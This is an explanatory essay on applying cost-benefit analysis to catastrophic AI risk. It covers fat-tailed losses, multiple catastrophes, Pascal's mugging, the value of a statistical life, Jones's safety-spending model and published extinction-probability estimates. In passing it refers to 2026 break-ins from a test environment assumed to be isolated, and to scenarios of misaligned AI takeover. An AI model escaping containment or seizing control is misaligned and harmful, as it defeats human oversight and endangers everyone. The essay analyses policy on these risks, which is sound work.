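In a reply to critics, Weitzman (2011) said he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the theorem's particular way of expressing them. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Both favoured studying extreme outcomes, but Nordhaus was much more confident that the usual cost-benefit method could handle them.

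Later economists mostly put a limit on the loss and asked how much the limit mattered. Pindyck compared a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution of global warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. If marginal utility stopped rising at a temperature increase below about 10°C, the thin-tailed distribution justified more spending, because it made moderately bad outcomes more likely. A fat tail alone therefore does not show that a stricter policy is better.

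Other limits make a large difference. Conte and Kelly describe a model by Newbold and Daigneault in which people would pay 10% of their consumption to avoid all warming if consumption could never fall below 0.5% of its present level. If it could fall to one ten-millionth, they would pay 99%. But Conte and Kelly add that this difference may not affect policy. They cite an estimate that a carbon-free economy would cost 7.4% of world output, so a willingness to pay 10% is already enough to justify it. Similarly, if a cheap AI rule passes a cost-benefit test with a low cap on the loss, there is no need to settle whether the cap should be ten times higher.

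### Several catastrophes at once

Even a finite willingness to pay can be misleading if society faces several catastrophes. Pindyck imagines twelve, each of which people would pay 10% of GDP to avert if it were the only one. They can't spend 120% of GDP on averting all twelve. But the other catastrophes also make the future poorer on average, which makes a further loss more painful and so more worth preventing. Pindyck expected the budget limit to outweigh this effect unless the catastrophes were few.

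Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, worked out which ones a society should avert. Let w be the share of consumption it would pay to avert a given catastrophe by itself, and c the share that averting it would cost. For each catastrophe, calculate

B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1

K = (1 − c)^(1 − η) − 1

where η, again, is aversion to risk and is greater than 1. Society should choose the set of catastrophes for which

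(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

is largest. The benefits add, while the costs multiply, because each new project takes its share from people whom the earlier projects have already made poorer.

Suppose that η is 2 and that averting each of Pindyck's twelve catastrophes costs 6% of consumption. Averting any one of them passes a cost-benefit test by itself, since people would pay 10%. But the ratio rises from 1 when society averts none to a maximum of 1.153 when it averts seven, then falls to 1.11 when it averts all twelve. Society should therefore avert seven and accept the risk of the other five, even though it would pay 57% of its consumption to avert all twelve. Martin and Pindyck found that when the catastrophes differ, the best set to avert doesn't always consist of those with the highest ratios of benefit to cost.

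This interaction hardly matters for a rule that costs $2 billion a year, about 0.002% of world output. It would matter for a long halt to AI development, which could cost several per cent of output and would compete with protection against pandemics and nuclear war. Martin and Pindyck also treat catastrophes as independent, which is doubtful for AI. Better defences against pandemics would reduce the harm from an AI-designed pathogen, and therefore the benefit of a rule against such pathogens. An analyst who credited both measures with preventing the same deaths would count the benefit twice.

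### When the risk assessment may be wrong

Alvaro de Rújula, who led a collider-safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the Brookhaven risk limits by the world's population, as Kent had done. Kent replied that nobody would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, the expected toll over its planned ten years at the tighter of the two limits. If losing many lives at once is at least as bad as losing the same number separately, accepting the risk is no better than accepting 120 certain deaths.

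Kent also compared the limits with British policy on nuclear waste, which did not allow a yearly risk above one in a million of an accident that might kill about five people. Applying the same standard to an accident that would kill everyone would require a yearly probability well below 1 in 10^15, and counting future generations could lower that to 1 in 10^22. Kent acknowledged that these standards leave out the benefits of the experiment and that critics might find them impossibly strict. Such critics would be partly right, because hardly any safety argument is reliable enough to establish a probability of 1 in 10^15. The standard could therefore rule out almost any activity if somebody can describe how it might destroy the world.

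Both groups of physicists and Kent made mistakes in the debate. One group wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent objected. The other wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, although the group's own limit was consistent with a high chance of disaster in that time. Kent's published paper mistakenly doubled the weaker limit, and a correction in 2015 reduced the corresponding toll from 12,000 to 6,000 expected deaths a year.

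Mistakes like these matter a great deal when the calculated risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the probability of a disaster X according to whether the safety argument A is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X | A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at 1 in 1 billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times the argument's own figure. Refining the original calculation would barely change the total. Reducing the total would require making the argument more trustworthy, for example by finding independent reasons for the same conclusion.

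AI developers have already made this kind of error. Before the break-ins of 2026, any calculation that assumed the models' test environment was isolated would have greatly underestimated the risk. But analysts can't determine how large a risk is just by doubting a safety argument. They also have to estimate the chance of disaster if the argument fails, and a critic who could choose that number freely could make any technology look unacceptable.

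### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this worry with a story. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain that the mugger is lying. But the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until even a minute chance of receiving it has a higher expected value than the wallet. If Pascal places no limit on how valuable a reward can be, and his doubts don't grow as fast as the promises, he has to hand over the wallet.

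*Rules for Robots*, by James Broughel, makes the same objection to some arguments for AI regulation. Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that people can use the threat of extinction to justify any cost, however remote the risk. Governments that followed a simple cost-benefit analysis would then bankrupt themselves "chasing phantom risks". In such cases, he would set the calculation aside and require empirical evidence that the problem exists and proof that the proposed solution would work. He accepts strict rules where harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, such as for software that would make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens.

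Another version of the objection concerns future generations. Matheny's case for preventing extinction counts all the people who might live if humanity survives. If that number is large enough, reducing the risk by one part in a trillion can appear more valuable than saving millions of people today. The tiny probability may be the chance that such a populous future will exist, or that a particular action will secure it. Someone can reject this argument and still believe that extinction within a few decades is quite likely.

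The usual reply is that the AI probabilities in dispute aren't tiny. Many AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at several per cent, and people often act on chances of that size. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, notes that climate scientists call events with a probability of up to 5% "extremely unlikely", a description that also fits most car crashes and early deaths people insure against. The economist Charles Jones's model also shows that spending on AI safety can be justified without counting future generations.

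This reply succeeds against anyone who dismisses a 1% risk just because it is below 50%. The base example isn't Pascalian, because it uses a yearly risk of 1%, although someone may still think that estimate is far too high. Broughel's demand for empirical evidence is too strict for a disaster that can happen only once, since conclusive evidence would arrive too late. It would be more reasonable to require evidence about the steps leading to the disaster, such as how often containment fails.

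The reply fails when the result depends on a different probability from the one quoted. An advocate might cite a 1% chance of some AI catastrophe but get nearly all the expected loss from a one-in-a-million chance that it leads to something vastly worse. Or the risk may be 1% but the rule may lower it by only one part in a million, so the rule has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a disaster. The reply also assumes that the 1% has some basis, since a mugger who learned that people ignore tiny probabilities could claim a larger one.

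To tell these cases apart, an analyst can use Nordhaus's earthquake exercise, which removes the least likely outcomes from the calculation and checks whether the rule still passes. Suppose another rule, also costing $2 billion, would cut by a tenth a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of a loss valued at $10 quintillion. By this calculation, it prevents $10 billion in expected losses a year, twice as much as the rule in the base example. If the analyst ignores outcomes with a yearly probability below one in a million, the base rule still passes, but this one has no benefit left. Weitzman objected to discarding such outcomes at an arbitrary cutoff, and failing the exercise doesn't prove that a rule is worthless. But the case for this rule rests entirely on the 1 in 100 million estimate. That estimate would need much better support than a calculation that could be wrong one time in a thousand.

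## Valuing lives and the spending they justify

When a catastrophe kills many people, most of the loss, L, comes from the deaths, so the expected-cost test depends on how analysts value deaths in dollars. US agencies do this with the value of a statistical life (VSL). Several economists have used the same figure to estimate how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone.

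### Where the value of a statistical life comes from

The value of a statistical life (VSL) measures how much money people give up for small reductions in their own risk of death. Suppose 10,000 workers would each accept $1,000 a year less in pay for a job that lowers their yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Together they give up $10 million a year, and on average one fewer of them dies each year, so their VSL is $10 million. This figure describes how they trade money against small risks, not how much money they would accept in exchange for certain death.

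Shulman and Thornley write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies base the value they place on a life mainly on wages in dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

At a VSL of $10 million, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. That is about six times the $550 trillion that Stix and colleagues used for human extinction, a figure that counts only economic impact.

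### From small risks to everyone's death

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a reasonable guide to what people would pay to avoid a 1% risk of death, but it exaggerates what they could pay to avoid a much larger one. If people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk, their VSL is $10 million, but they can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death. By the same multiplication, removing a 10% risk would be worth $1 million to each person, which is more than most people have. Removing a 1% risk would be worth $100,000, which is more than a year of average American income, though people could pay that over a decade or two.

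The multiplication also assumes that human extinction is as bad as the same number of separate deaths. Extinction might be worse, since it also prevents all future lives. But the economist Judith Chevalier doubted that societies act as if it were even as bad as the separate deaths. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), she estimated how highly the United States values lives when it pays for protection against asteroids.

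Chevalier put the yearly chance of an asteroid collision fatal to the United States, or to a substantial part of it, at 2.4 in a million. If NASA's work halved that risk for ten years, it prevented about 4,100 expected deaths. A generous estimate of the total cost is $3 billion, or about $0.75 million per life, which is a tenth of Chevalier's benchmark value. This figure is rough because it treats an asteroid that would destroy one American city as if it would kill the whole population. Leaving those asteroids out raises the implied value per life to about $1.2 million, which is still very low.

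People may care about preventing extinction even if their governments spend little on it. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Voters may find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough on a very unlikely event. A country that pays for asteroid defence also protects everyone else, which gives each government a reason to let others pay. The asteroid spending figure is therefore better evidence of what governments will spend than of what they should spend.

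### Jones's model of safety spending

The most detailed attempt to apply the VSL to AI is by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical person who divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period, perhaps ten years long, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as safety spending rises. The person chooses x to maximise

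u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life if humanity survives, and β discounts that future value. The model takes the growth of income as given. It also ignores future generations unless the analyst adds them to V.

At the best level of spending, one more dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as one more dollar of consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, that condition becomes

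s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. For a rough lower bound, Jones used an effectiveness of 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. The value of life is $10 million divided by average yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. The product is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

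and Jones concluded that it could be optimal to spend at least 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

The full model allows for diminishing returns by setting

δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ × e^(−kx))

The parameters correspond closely to the terms of the expected-cost test.

- δ₀ is the risk without any safety spending. It plays the part of p, but it covers the whole period. Jones's 1% over ten years is about 0.1% a year.
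- φ is the share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove, which Jones set at a half.
- k measures how quickly spending removes that share. Jones assumed that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%.
- The risk reduction, r, is φ × (1 − e^(−kx)), so it depends on how much society spends.
- V corresponds to L, expressed per person.

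With these values, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, so r is a third. If the risk without spending is 0.5%, the optimum falls to 8.3% of GDP, and if it is 2%, the optimum rises to 23.2%.

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values. The risk varied from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the VSL from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. The average is not a recommended budget, because a government has to choose one level of spending without knowing which run describes the real world, and the best single choice generally differs from the average of the best choices for each run.

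These results appear in both the January and March 2025 drafts of Jones's paper. The abstract of the published chapter, in a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, repeats the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones again gave average spending of slightly more than 8%, with zero spending in about a third of the runs.

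### When the best amount is nothing

Spending nothing is optimal when even the first dollar costs more than it achieves. A dollar of safety costs u′(y), the value of a dollar of consumption to someone who has not yet given any up. It gains −δ′(0) × β × V, which equals k × φ × δ₀ × β × V. Dividing the gain by the cost shows that society should spend nothing if

k × φ × δ₀ × β × V / u′(y) < 1

Everything after k in this expression is the willingness to pay (WTP), the most that people would give to remove all the removable risk. Jones approximated k by ξ × T, where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove and T is the number of years in the period. The condition for spending nothing is then

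ξ × T × WTP < 1

In Jones's baseline, WTP is 0.6 years' income, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3 and some spending is worthwhile. If safety spending were a fifth as effective, the left side would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The best amount would also be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

The calculation mixes two units of time, which makes the percentages much too high. Jones's baseline person would pay at most 0.6 years' income to eliminate all of the removable risk, which is half the total. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years amounts to 1.58 years' income, more than twice that maximum, and removes only two-thirds of the removable risk.

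The model measures income and spending in ten-year periods but mistakenly measures the value of life in years of consumption. A life worth 180 years of consumption should count as 18 ten-year periods, but the model counts it as 180. As a check, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75% is worth $25,000 per person at a VSL of $10 million, but in the baseline it costs a year's GDP, about $86,000 per person.

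With matching units, the left side of the condition is about 0.3, or 0.4 without Jones's approximation, and optimal spending in the baseline case is zero. Spending nothing would also be optimal in more than four-fifths of the simulations, rather than a third. The rough figure of 1.8% still holds, but as the total for the whole period as a share of one year's GDP, or about 0.18% a year over ten years.

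The following table gives Jones's results next to the ten-year risk that would justify any spending at all once the units match.

| Assumption | Optimal spending according to Jones | Risk needed to justify any spending, with matching units |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP a year | 2.4% |
| Spending can remove 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Spending can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 1.5% |
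| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | Just over 1% |
| VSL of $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.6% |

Even when corrected to use matching units, the model supports very large budgets if the risk is high enough. At a risk of 5%, the median answer in some surveys of AI researchers, optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP a year. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes a different objection: Jones and others assume that misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering its incentives to help or harm them.

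The assumption about effectiveness matters just as much, and it is a guess. In his August 2025 slides, Jones called it "straightforward" to justify spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP. That is roughly $290 per American, so the spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 3 in 100,000. At the baseline effectiveness, it would lower the chance by only about 1 in 100,000. But the first money spent should go to the best safety measures, which could easily be three times as effective as the model assumes. Spending $100 billion is therefore quite defensible, and much easier to defend than spending 8% of GDP a year.

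### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones introduced the model with a comparison to the pandemic that doesn't depend on the model's units. The United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Many experts put the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade or two at least as high, so a similar effort might be worthwhile.

Jones acknowledged that the comparison has many limitations. The pandemic was fairly short, and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier model, Hall, Jones and Klenow estimated that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, based on an early mortality figure of 0.44%. People also lost some of the 4% involuntarily, for example when a shop closed because its customers stayed at home.

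The comparison also leaves out r. The 0.3% is the share of people who died despite the precautions, whereas the benefit of the precautions was the deaths they prevented. Four per cent of GDP is about $3,400 per person. At a VSL of $10 million, losing that much was worthwhile if it saved at least 0.034% of the population, or about 115,000 Americans. Spending the same amount once on AI safety would be worthwhile if it removed about a thirtieth of a 1% risk. Spending 4% every year for ten years would have to remove about a third of that risk.

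Chevalier objected that people who stayed home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and that governments that paid for vaccines could give them to their own citizens first. But with AI, as with asteroids, each country has a reason to let others pay, and some might even take more risks when a rival slows down. This objection is about who will pay. It doesn't lower the value of the lives saved and, if anything, is a reason for governments to coordinate.

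Lashkari (2025), in a *Discussion* of Jones's paper, pointed out that Covid-19 was clearly linked to individual deaths and that the costs of responding were well defined. The AI risk is more speculative, and it is less clear what the money would buy. The second difference is the more serious problem for the comparison. Governments in 2020 knew that keeping people apart would slow the virus, even if they didn't know by how much, but nobody has comparable evidence about how far a given amount of safety spending would lower the chance of extinction.

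### Growiec and Prettner on risk aversion

Jones assumed that AI development would go ahead, while Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asked whether society should want it to. They compared a future without transformative AI, which they defined as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, to a future with it. In the first, the economy grows by 1.75% a year and nobody faces extra risk. In the second, growth is much faster, but there is some chance that everyone dies immediately.

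Let W₀ be the total discounted wellbeing in the safe future and W₁ the total with transformative AI if all goes well. The highest chance of extinction that society should accept is the one that makes both futures equally good:

highest acceptable risk = 1 − W₀ / W₁

Growiec and Prettner's formula for wellbeing depends on η, the measure of risk aversion that Weitzman also used. If η is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow without limit. If η is 2, wellbeing is 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of the level people need to survive, so wellbeing can never exceed 1.

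The two assumptions lead to very different answers. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 45% if η is 1, but only about 1 in 87,000 if η is 2. Growiec and Prettner considered the case where extinction is certain but happens later. In that case, transformative AI is worth having if humanity survives for at least 42 years afterwards when η is 1, or 379 years when η is 2.

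Much of this gap comes from a less visible assumption about present consumption. The paper's thresholds fit a level about 47,000 times what people need to survive. At that level, with η at 2, people already have 99.998% of the wellbeing they could ever have, so even unlimited wealth would add too little to justify more than a tiny risk.

The VSL is a useful check on this assumption. If 40 remaining years of life are worth 180 years of consumption, a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption. Under Growiec and Prettner's assumptions with η at 2, it is worth about 47,000. If we choose the survival level so that a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption, the highest acceptable risk becomes about 10% when η is 2 and 65% when η is 1. Risk aversion still makes a large difference, but it changes the highest acceptable risk about sixfold rather than 39,000-fold.

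Researchers also disagree on the right value of η. Growiec and Prettner considered 2 realistic. Lashkari noted that the rate at which the VSL rises with income implies a value between about 0.3 and 0.8, while Pindyck reported economists' estimates ranging from 1.5 to 4. Growiec and Prettner added that the people who decide whether to build such AI, including the heads of AI companies, may be less averse to risk than the public. That helps explain what companies do, but it gives governments little reason to adopt the same preferences.

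Even with η at 1, Growiec and Prettner found that society would give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Society could bear this because consumption in that scenario grows by 30% a year, so people who gave up 87.5% would return to their present standard of living in about seven years. The result is therefore a poor guide to what society could afford if AI made the economy grow more slowly. It also assumes that the entire risk is removed, which no known rule could do.

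### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need any special theory of extinction to justify spending more to prevent catastrophes. They consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They calculate from published estimates that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They then propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and estimate how much these would benefit Americans.

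1. The measures lower the chance of such a catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. In a population of 330 million, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
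4. If all the benefits arrive after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, they are worth $646 billion today.

The measures therefore pass a cost-benefit test even with a low VSL and a high discount rate. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

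Shulman and Thornley also tried a stricter method used by health economists, which puts a price on each year of healthy life instead of each death. At $100,000 per year of life, the benefit is about $412 billion and the safety measures barely pass a cost-benefit test. At $50,000, the benefit would be about $206 billion and the measures would fail as a set, though Shulman and Thornley believe many would still pass individually.

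The weakest step is the assumption that the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This restates the assumption in a way that makes it sound modest. The measures break even at a reduction of 0.062 percentage points, so the conservative case would fail if the true reduction were half as large as they assume.

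Pandemic prevention has better support because the argument for it doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe have happened about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost.

AI safety and governance would take at most $10 billion of the proposal's roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, most of which is for biosecurity. The package as a whole passes the cost-benefit test, but that doesn't show that the AI spending would pass on its own. By the same conservative calculation, though, $10 billion is well spent on AI if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by only 0.0015 percentage points.

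### What counting future generations changes

All of these results can be obtained without counting people who have not been born. Counting them increases L by an amount that depends on how many the analyst includes and how much weight each one gets. When Jones added one future generation as large as the present population, and gave each member twice the value of a middle-aged American, average optimal spending in the simulations rose from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP.

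Counting all future people, as Matheny does, makes a far larger difference. Suppose a trillion more people might live, and each life is worth $10 million. A $2 billion rule would then break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 5 billion. If only the 340 million Americans alive today count, the rule would have to lower the chance by about 1 in 1.7 million. Ordinary discounting removes most of this effect, since at 3% a year a life 500 years from now counts for less than one two-millionth as much as a life today. The argument for spending heavily on the distant future therefore works only if future lives are not discounted in this way.

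Shulman and Thornley want governments to leave this argument aside. They think it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minute reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept those sacrifices. They also think it adds little in practice, because many of the measures that best protect future generations already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each additional measure reduces risk by less. For example, if the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen is 1% and each of two safeguards would halve it, the first removes 0.5 percentage points and the second only 0.25.

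They would still let governments pay for some measures that mainly help future people, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation, if today's citizens want to pay for them. An average contribution of $5 a year per American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

The argument works well for cheap measures such as safety research, which are justified whether or not future generations are counted. It is weaker for a long delay to AI development. Most of the harm from a delay would fall on people alive today, including older people who might die before new treatments arrived, while most of the possible benefit would go to people not yet born. Counting future generations could therefore easily reverse the conclusion about a delay.

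### From a national budget to a particular rule

Jones, Growiec and Prettner, and Shulman and Thornley all ask how much society should be willing to pay for safety. A legislator has to decide whether a particular rule is worth its cost, and a large optimal budget doesn't show that it is. A law that made companies spend $2 billion a year on reports nobody used would fail the expected-cost test even if the country should be spending 8% of GDP on safety.

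Rules can also slow AI development, and Jones's model doesn't include the cost of that delay. Lashkari noted that most proposals for reducing AI risk would affect development itself, so it is hard to treat safety spending as a separate choice. Jones's earlier paper on growth and existential risk examines how intensively to use AI, but not whether to adopt any particular rule.

Whether the rule in the base example passes depends heavily on r. The rule costs $2 billion a year, or $20 billion over a decade. Suppose the risk is human extinction, with Jones's probability of about 0.1% a year, and only American lives count, at $10 million each. The expected loss is then $3.4 trillion a year, so the rule breaks even if it removes 0.06% of the risk. The base example assumes that it removes 10%, which makes the benefit 170 times the cost. But at the baseline effectiveness in Jones's model, $20 billion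 would remove about 0.02% of the risk, and the rule would cost more than the benefit it produced.

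## How likely a catastrophe is and how much of the risk a rule removes

Many researchers and forecasters have published figures that people use for p, the yearly chance of a catastrophe without a rule. Very few have tried to estimate r, the share of that risk the rule removes, although the benefit depends on r as much as on p.

### Estimates of the chance of catastrophe

The most cited figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which included several questions about extinction. One question, with no time limit, asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for a version about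 the next 100 years.

The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. An analyst who gives every respondent equal weight in an expected-cost calculation should use the mean, which can triple the estimated benefit of a rule compared with using the median. The estimate also depends on the choice of respondents. Before hearing the discussion, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question.

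A later round of the survey, run in December 2024 with 1,580 researchers, gave a figure of 10%, according to Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*. That figure had no time limit either.

Forecasting panels usually estimate the chance of a catastrophe by a set date. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and AI specialists. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median specialist put it at 3%. Both groups answered before the release of ChatGPT. In the same year another group of forecasters, Samotsvety, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25% (Li Gan, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, 2026).

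Individual estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of these estimates are for extinction and others are for a permanent loss of human control, and the list gives no dates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a more specific estimate in September 2026. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

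The highest recent figure from a policy proposal is a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It appears in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suppose that AI "takeoff" lasts 18 months at full speed and carries this risk. They define takeoff as the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They use these numbers "for the sake of example" and stress that they are highly uncertain about both the speed and the danger.

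### Why the figures are not interchangeable

The expected-cost test needs a yearly probability. If P is the chance of a catastrophe over T years and the risk is the same every year, then

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 5% chance of catastrophe can be converted to an annual chance only if it comes with a time period. Over a decade it is about 0.51% a year, and over a century about 0.05% a year. For a $5 trillion loss, the rule in the base example breaks even at 0.4% a year, so it is worth its cost if the 5% covers a decade but not if it covers a century.

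| Who gave the estimate | Outcome and period | Estimate | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | None |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | Mean 14.4% | 0.16% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% | 0.005% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% | 0.04% |
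| Samotsvety, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 0.37% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Above 10% | Above 1% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Takeover during a full-speed takeoff | 75% | None |

The dated estimates differ by a factor of about 200, but even the low ones are high by engineering standards. Globaia points out that the specialists' yearly figure is four times the limit for the failure of a single dam.

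The formula spreads the risk evenly over the century, which is unrealistic for AI. If the 5% risk for a century all fell within five years, it would be about 1% a year during those years and zero in the other 95. A rule that applied only during those five years would then bring much more benefit for its cost than the century average suggests, provided legislators knew which years they were.

The 75% figure assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens, so an analyst has to multiply it by the chance of such a takeoff. The group's *AI 2040* scenario puts the chance of a full-speed race at 25% to 50%, according to Timewell, a Japanese site that summarised it. If that race is as dangerous as the worked example, it contributes a takeover risk of 19% to 38%, or roughly 2% to 5% a year when spread over ten years. Entering 75% as p would overstate this annual risk at least fifteenfold.

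None of these estimates covers the smaller disasters that American laws also address. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but not in any of the surveys. The yearly chance of such an attack is presumably higher than that of extinction, and an analyst would have to estimate it separately.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on estimates of the probability of AI extinction. They found no record or theory for AI extinction comparable to insurers' records of car crashes or astronomers' theory of orbits. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and they saw no reason to think anyone's judgement was accurate.

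A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimate of extinction risk is accurate, because ordinary scoring hardly tests how well people judge very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.01% chance. If none of the events happens, that result is less than three times as likely under the lower forecasts as under the higher ones, although the forecasts differ by a factor of 100. Someone could therefore be excellent at forecasting elections and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about the chance of extinction.

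Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a risk estimate that depends on one group's intuitions doesn't provide one. They preferred policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

One reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to give a number. A legislature that rejects a rule on cost-benefit grounds has judged that p × r × L is less than C + D, even if no one has written down p. Some decision rules, such as maximin, which chooses the option with the least bad worst case, don't use probabilities, but they need their own defence. Another reply is that the steps towards a catastrophe, such as containment failures, do leave evidence.

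Narayanan and Kapoor are right that estimates of the probability of catastrophe are too imprecise to settle a close case, and averaging more opinions doesn't help if the experts share the same mistaken assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that work across a range of estimates, but someone still has to choose the range. If a rule passes the expected-cost test at both ends of that range, the disagreement about the probability doesn't matter.

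Estimates of how likely a catastrophe is can vary widely. If the risk of extinction is 0.005% a year, as the superforecasters estimated, and only American lives are counted, at $10 million each, the expected loss is about $166 billion a year. A $2 billion rule would break even if it removed 1.2% of that risk, but it is hard to show that the rule would remove even that much.

### The change in risk

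The benefit of a rule depends on how much it reduces the risk, so a rule can be well worth its cost even if the remaining risk is very high.

In an example from the AI Futures Project, Lifland and co-authors propose that outside assessors with employee-level access to each company estimate the risk of its activities over the coming period, and that the government set a maximum for that risk. Companies would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that their systems are acceptably safe. Lifland and co-authors suppose that this regime would lower the takeover risk from 75% to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The risk reduction, r, is then 35/75, or about 47%.

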